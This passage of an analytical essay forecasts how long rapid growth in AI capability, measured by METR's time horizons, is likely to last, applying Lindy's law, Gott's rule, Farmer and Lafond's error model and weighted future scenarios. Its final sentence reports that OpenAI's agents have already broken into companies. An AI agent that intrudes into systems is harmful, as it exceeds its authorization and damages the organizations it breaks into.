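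Ord's answer has limits. The Lindy effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially with age, as it does for people later in life. It also fades in the long run if the forecaster is certain that the hazard has some minimum above zero. The hazard for growth in training compute probably has such a minimum, because that growth depends on spending that can't outgrow the economy for long. AI ability is harder to judge, since new training methods may allow further gains. Lindy's law is therefore more plausible for AI ability in general than for any one training method or for companies' spending on training.

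### When forecasters notice a trend

Caves shows that once a trend's age is known, forecasters don't need to adjust for long trends being more likely to be noticed than short ones. At a random moment, a 40-year trend is twice as likely as a 20-year trend to be under way, but if it is under way, it is half as likely to be in its seventh year. The two trends are therefore equally likely to be found in their seventh year. Gott accepts this for forecasters who have data on typical lengths, but not for those who start from complete ignorance.

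Selection bias still matters for anyone who uses historical averages. If historians rarely record short growth periods, the true average may be well below 20 years. Lindy's law doesn't need these records because it uses only the age of the trend itself. Missing periods of less than seven years also don't matter for a trend that has already lasted seven, because a forecaster only needs to know what happened to trends that lasted at least that long.

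A more serious problem is that people may not ask the question at a random point in a trend's life. Gott would not apply his rule at a friend's wedding, because guests come to see a marriage begin. People are asking about AI trends now because AI has recently become impressive and expensive, which may happen at a particular stage of a trend. If trends attract the most attention just before they level off, Gott's rule overestimates how much longer they will last, and if they attract it soon after they take off, the rule underestimates it. Assuming a random moment is a reasonable default until someone shows which is more common, but it is a guess about how attention works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

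### Choosing a start date and a unit

The start date is also a choice, and Alexander admits that people date the present era of AI to 2019 "sort of arbitrarily". He mentions 2017 as an alternative, and starting there would lower the chance that the trend ends within two years to 18%. He advises counting from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, so by that standard the trend is two years old and the chance rises to 50%.

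The right start date depends on the question. A forecaster should count from 2024 to estimate whether the time horizon will keep doubling every 89 days, but from 2019 to estimate whether AI will keep improving quickly, even if only at the earlier, slower pace. The 50% and 22% estimates can both be right, because a return to the slower pace would end the first trend but not the second. A forecaster who gives such an estimate should therefore also say which trend it refers to.

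The choice of unit is a bigger problem. Ord points out that the Lindy effect can apply to quantities other than time, such as the number of people who have bought an album, so a trend's age could be counted in doublings. At a constant growth rate, this makes no difference, because the doublings are spread evenly over the years. But the time horizon's growth has sped up. Seven years at an average of 196 days per doubling is about 13 doublings, and two more years at 89 days per doubling would add about 8.2. The chance that the trend ends within two years becomes 8.2 ÷ (13 + 8.2), or 39%, and the median forecast of the time remaining falls from seven years to about three.

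Measuring a trend's age by the computing used so far, instead of by years, gives a far more extreme result. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the total used since the trend began will be about 25 times as large in two years. Someone who treats the present as a random point in the trend's eventual total therefore gets a 96% chance that growth ends within two years.

Gott reasons in a similar way about people. He argues that humanity is very unlikely to colonise the whole Galaxy, because if it did, everyone alive today would be among the first billionth of all humans. Here he treats himself as a random person, whereas in his Berlin Wall example he treats his visit as a random moment. The two approaches give very different forecasts if the number of people or computations grows exponentially.

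A defender of the rule could choose between years and doublings based on what might end the trend. Years suit outside threats, such as a recession or a legal ban, which can arrive at any time, however fast the technology is improving. Doublings suit a ceiling on growth, because each doubling brings the trend closer to it. This approach is sensible, but it requires a view about what will cause the slowdown, and Alexander recommends the rule for people who have no such view.

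### Whether past growth periods fit any of these laws

AI Impacts dates the stalls in its eleven series, which allows a rough test. The dates yield 24 periods of progress that lasted at least five years, one more than AI Impacts counts. Eighteen ended in a plateau or marked slowdown, and six were still going when the data ended. The table shows how many of the periods that reached a given age lasted to twice that age, leaving out those whose data ended too soon to tell. The "mean of 20 years" columns use the same constant and rising hazards as before.

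| From age | To age | Periods that got there | Median version of Lindy's law | Mean version of Lindy's law | Constant hazard, mean of 20 years | Rising hazard, mean of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 19 of 23 (83%) | 50% | 25% | 78% | 86% |
| 10 | 20 | 7 of 16 (44%) | 50% | 25% | 61% | 55% |
| 20 | 40 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 50% | 25% | 37% | 9% |

The median version of Lindy's law is fairly accurate for periods that had already lasted ten years, but it badly underestimates how many younger ones would continue. The mean version underestimates survival at every age. A constant hazard comes closest overall, though the comparison favors it because its 20-year mean comes from the same list of periods. Of the 21 periods that lasted at least seven years, only two ended before they were nine, whereas Alexander's 22% chance of ending in that time would imply four or five.

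This list is not good enough evidence to put the true chance at about 10%. It probably has too few short periods, and several series begin when growth was already under way, which makes some periods look shorter than they were. Land speed alone supplies three of the 24 periods, so they are not independent cases. Lienhard's collection is even less suitable, because none of its records is shorter than 17 years. Taken literally, it implies that a seven-year-old trend is certain to last another ten.

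A proper test would need a list of trends chosen without knowing how long they would last. A researcher could, for instance, take every measure of performance in engineering handbooks from 1950 and follow each one forward, including those that engineers soon stopped reporting. The researcher would have to use the same rule to date the start and end of every growth period, and count periods still under way as unfinished. To distinguish a 22% chance of ending within two years from a 10% chance, by the usual statistical standards, the researcher would need about 70 independent trends that had reached the age of seven. Separating trends with a known ceiling from those without one would require several times as many.

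## How far ahead a trend can be extrapolated

Even while a growth period lasts, some years bring more progress than others, so a forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly the uncertainty grows. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For many past years, they used the latest six years of data available at that point to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

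They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock whose typical size is K. Each year's change starts from wherever the last one ended, so the cost has no tendency to return to its old trend line after a shock. The forecaster estimates μ by dividing the total change in y by the number of years, so only the first and last data points affect the estimate.

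Forecasts go wrong because shocks accumulate and because the estimate of μ is itself off. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks and the τ²/m term from the error in μ. The factor in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate K too. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the error in μ matters more than the new shocks.

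| Years ahead | Typical error with 7 yearly changes | Typical error with 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 K | 1.5 K |
| 5 | 3.6 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 6.0 K | 3.7 K |
| 20 | 10.8 K | 5.9 K |

Farmer and Lafond use solar power as an example. A watt of solar modules cost $0.82 in 2013. Over the previous 33 yearly changes, the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. The central forecast for 2030 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or $0.15. For a forecast τ = 17 years ahead, based on m = 33 yearly changes, τ + τ²/m is 25.8, so the typical error in the logarithm of the price is about 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76. The chance that modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013 would then be about 1%.

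The real forecasts had larger errors than this formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the typical error for solar rose to about 1.03 and the chance of a higher price to 5%. Their 95% range for 2030 runs from about 2 cents to about $1.20. The top of that range is about 60 times the bottom, even though solar modules had one of the longer records in the collection.

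Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. In the five fastest (hard disks, transistors, memory chips, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), K was between 50% and 100% of the yearly improvement. A forecaster with seven years of data on a trend like these would typically misdate a threshold two years away by one to two years, and a threshold five years away by roughly two to three and a half years. These are cost trends and AI ability is not a cost, so they are only a rough guide to the size of error to expect from AI trends that began in 2019.

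### What the test leaves out

Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data on them existed. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53, and the chemical series stop early because they come from a book published in 1972. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They decided what to drop by looking at each full record, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The test therefore probably leaves out some trends that improved at first and then reversed.

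The test includes some changes of trend within the data, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence for forecasts of five or ten years. It is weak evidence about whether a trend will end several decades from now, because most of the series have only 15 or 20 data points, while the median record in Lienhard's collection covers about 80 years. Farmer and Lafond also tried forecasts of up to 73 years and got similar results, but every forecast more than 34 years ahead came from one series, the price of American milk.

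The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, as one would expect if some growth periods had ended, but there is little data that far ahead.

### Counting doublings to a threshold

How much a trend's early end matters depends on how far the trend is from the level of interest. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses a month of human work (167 hours) as that level. This is partly because new employees often start to create value after about a month, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn a job the way they do.

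The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, when METR posted its result for Claude Mythos Preview. From there, a work-month of 167 hours is log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away. The last two columns apply the age rule, s ÷ (t + s), to a trend that is seven or two years old. Both ages are defensible because the four-month doubling time dates only from about 2024.

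| Task length | Doublings | Doubling time | Date reached | Chance of ending first, counting from 2019 | Chance of ending first, counting from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 3.4 | 4 months | June 2027 | 14% | 36% |
| Work-month | 3.4 | 7 months | April 2028 | 22% | – |
| Work-year | 7.0 | 4 months | September 2028 | 25% | 54% |
| Work-year | 7.0 | 7 months | June 2030 | 37% | – |
| 125 work-years | 13.9 | 4 months | December 2030 | 40% | 70% |
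| 125 work-years | 13.9 | 7 months | June 2034 | 54% | – |

The variation in how long periods of rapid growth last matters little for forecasting when the trend will reach a work-month. Growth would have to end almost immediately to prevent that, and a slowdown from the fast trend to the seven-month pace would delay it by only ten months. For 125 work-years, the chance that growth ends first is 40% even using the more favourable age, which is too large for a forecast to ignore.

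The distances are uncertain. Sixteen hours is the edge of what METR could measure reliably, and if the true figure was twice as high, every date comes one doubling time earlier. The dates are later if the work must be more reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, gives horizons for the best models of 2025 of 2.5 hours at 50% success and 20–30 minutes at 80%. That gap is two to three doublings, or roughly 9 to 20 months. Counting doublings also assumes that each is as hard as the last, which Nguyen and Fithian found untrue for short tasks.

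Sources also define "a month" differently. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), counts every hour of a calendar month, day and night. This gives 43,830 minutes, 4.4 times METR's figure. Using the longer month adds 2.1 doublings, which take between 9 and 15 months.

### Forecasts that include an ending

A forecaster can allow for an ending by describing several possible futures and giving each a weight. The chance of reaching a threshold by a given date is then

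P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄

where each w is the weight on one future and each P is the chance of reaching the threshold in time if that future occurs. Mixing is a sensible response to having no single best method, and Tsai and colleagues, who reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation, report that no forecasting method is generally accepted as superior.

Hobbs and colleagues describe four possible futures for the time horizon: it keeps growing at its present rate, it stops growing once it has doubled, its growth slows so that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, or its growth accelerates so that each doubling takes 10% less time. They started from 2025 data and a doubling time of seven months. The next table applies their rules but starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and a first doubling that takes four months.

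| Future | Work-month reached | Work-year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| Continues | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Slows | December 2027 | February 2032 |
| Stops at 32 hours | Never | Never |

The weights should come from known limits on inputs where these exist, and from base rates otherwise. Suppose a forecaster uses the age rule, which gives a trend that began in 2019 a 40% chance of ending by the end of 2030. She guesses that a quarter of such endings are full stops, so she gives 10% to a stop and 30% to a slowdown. She then raises the slowdown to 40%, because spending on data centres cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. She splits the remaining 50% into 35% for continued growth and 15% for acceleration.

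With these weights, the chance of a work-month horizon by the end of 2028 is 90%, and the chance of a work-year horizon by the end of 2030 is 50%. If she replaces the age rule with a constant 5% chance each year that the trend ends, the figures rise to 95% and 70%. Her choice of base rate therefore changes the 2028 forecast by 5 percentage points and the 2030 forecast by 20.

The growth rate she assumes after a slowdown matters even more, so a forecast that gives only the probability of a slowdown omits the most important number. Under the OECD paper's rule, a slowdown delays the work-year to 2032. If growth only returned to seven-month doublings, the work-year would arrive in mid-2030, and her probability of reaching it by the end of that year would be 90% instead of 50%.

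METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months. This is a reason to put less weight on the trend stopping before late 2027, but only a modest one, because METR has no confidence in this conclusion and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

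### How published forecasts treat an ending

METR's 2025 paper gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when AI could do tasks that take a person a month of work. METR calculated it by varying the tasks, the models and its statistical choices, and extending the trend each time. The interval therefore measures only uncertainty about the past trend. METR acknowledged this, and said that most of its uncertainty comes from possible future changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which the interval covers.

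Some people in the industry plan the same way. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading developer assumed that the horizon would double every four months and would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. That projects about 20 months of growth without allowing for the trend to end. The omission matters little over so short a period, and the researcher presented the projection only as a planning assumption.

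The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is feasible. These forecasts leave out deliberate pauses, regulation and a loss of will to invest. A reader who wants an unconditional forecast of an event has to estimate both how likely the condition is to hold and how likely the event is if it doesn't. For example, if the condition has a 60% chance of holding and the project gives an event a 50% chance, the cases where the condition holds contribute 30 percentage points to the event's overall probability.

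Experts answering a survey can factor in the chance of a slowdown, but readers can't see how large a chance each expert assumed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The US uses 477 gigawatts on average, according to Hobbs and colleagues, so this comes to about 35 gigawatts. OpenAI's plans for 2027 alone come to about a third of that. The experts therefore seem either to have assumed a marked slowdown after 2027 or not to have believed plans like OpenAI's, and we can't tell which from the median.

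The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts the OECD paper's four futures and calls all of them plausible by 2030. It pairs each with a precedent: airliner speed for a stall, the discovery of antibiotics for a slowdown, Moore's law for continued growth and DNA sequencing for acceleration. It is the clearest of these forecasts that rapid growth could end. But Hobbs and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so readers can't use the four futures to weigh the downsides of a precaution against the chance of needing it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no group for a complete stop.

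### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI ability made since early 2025 have mostly underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and METR's trend of doubling every seven months implies 3.3 hours a year later. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a level the old trend would have reached only in March 2027. METR had warned in 2025 that growth might have sped up, but it had little confidence in the faster trend because only seven leading models supported it.

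Forecasts of a slowdown missed by more. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted levelled off at about 4.6 hours. So does the OECD paper's "stops" curve, at twice its starting value of 137 minutes. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours in January 2026, a month before the OECD paper came out. The OECD paper offers its curve only as an illustration, and a stall at some higher level remains possible.

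A third forecast is still unresolved. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, shared Ord's view that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to keep expanding, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The 2026 part of that prediction looks wrong so far. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them as continued exponential growth in some abilities.

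There was one early sign of a slowdown. Commenters on the post noticed that since OpenAI's o3 model, horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than horizons at 50%, and that Claude Opus 4.6 fit the slower trend. Measurement noise may therefore explain part of Opus 4.6's jump to 12 hours.

Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In October, METR estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

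Mowshowitz takes METR's finding to mean that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that progress is behind that scenario. Naam looked at AI use inside OpenAI and Google and found that the tasks AI completes in real work are far shorter than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either implied.

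Both can be right, because METR's estimate for Anthropic rests on tasks that are easy to check and Naam's data come from messier work. *AI 2027* looks too slow or too fast depending on which measure is used. The six forecasts are also closer to one test than to six, because they all concern the same two years of unusually rapid progress. In Farmer and Lafond's much larger collection, the long-range errors tended to be in the opposite direction.

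### When a plateau comes too late to matter

A technology's effects can keep spreading after its performance stops improving. Airliners stopped getting much faster around 1960, but air travel kept spreading for decades. In the OECD paper's scenario where AI progress stalls, companies likewise keep building products on AI's existing abilities. Adoption takes time even when the technology has stopped improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that programmers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years, while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

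A measure can also rise while its effects lag behind. METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI, which calls for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. If the level that matters is being able to choose research directions, an AI system that can do a work-month of easily checked software tasks may still fall well short of it. Hobbs and colleagues stop their curves at one month because they think the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that, so the work-year dates above are doubtful even if growth never slows.

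A forecaster therefore has to say which level of capability matters before asking whether growth will end. METR could not rule out that a system with a time horizon of one work-month, even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm. A plateau at 32 hours would reassure someone worried about that level, but not someone worried about AI agents breaking into companies, because OpenAI's agents have already done so.
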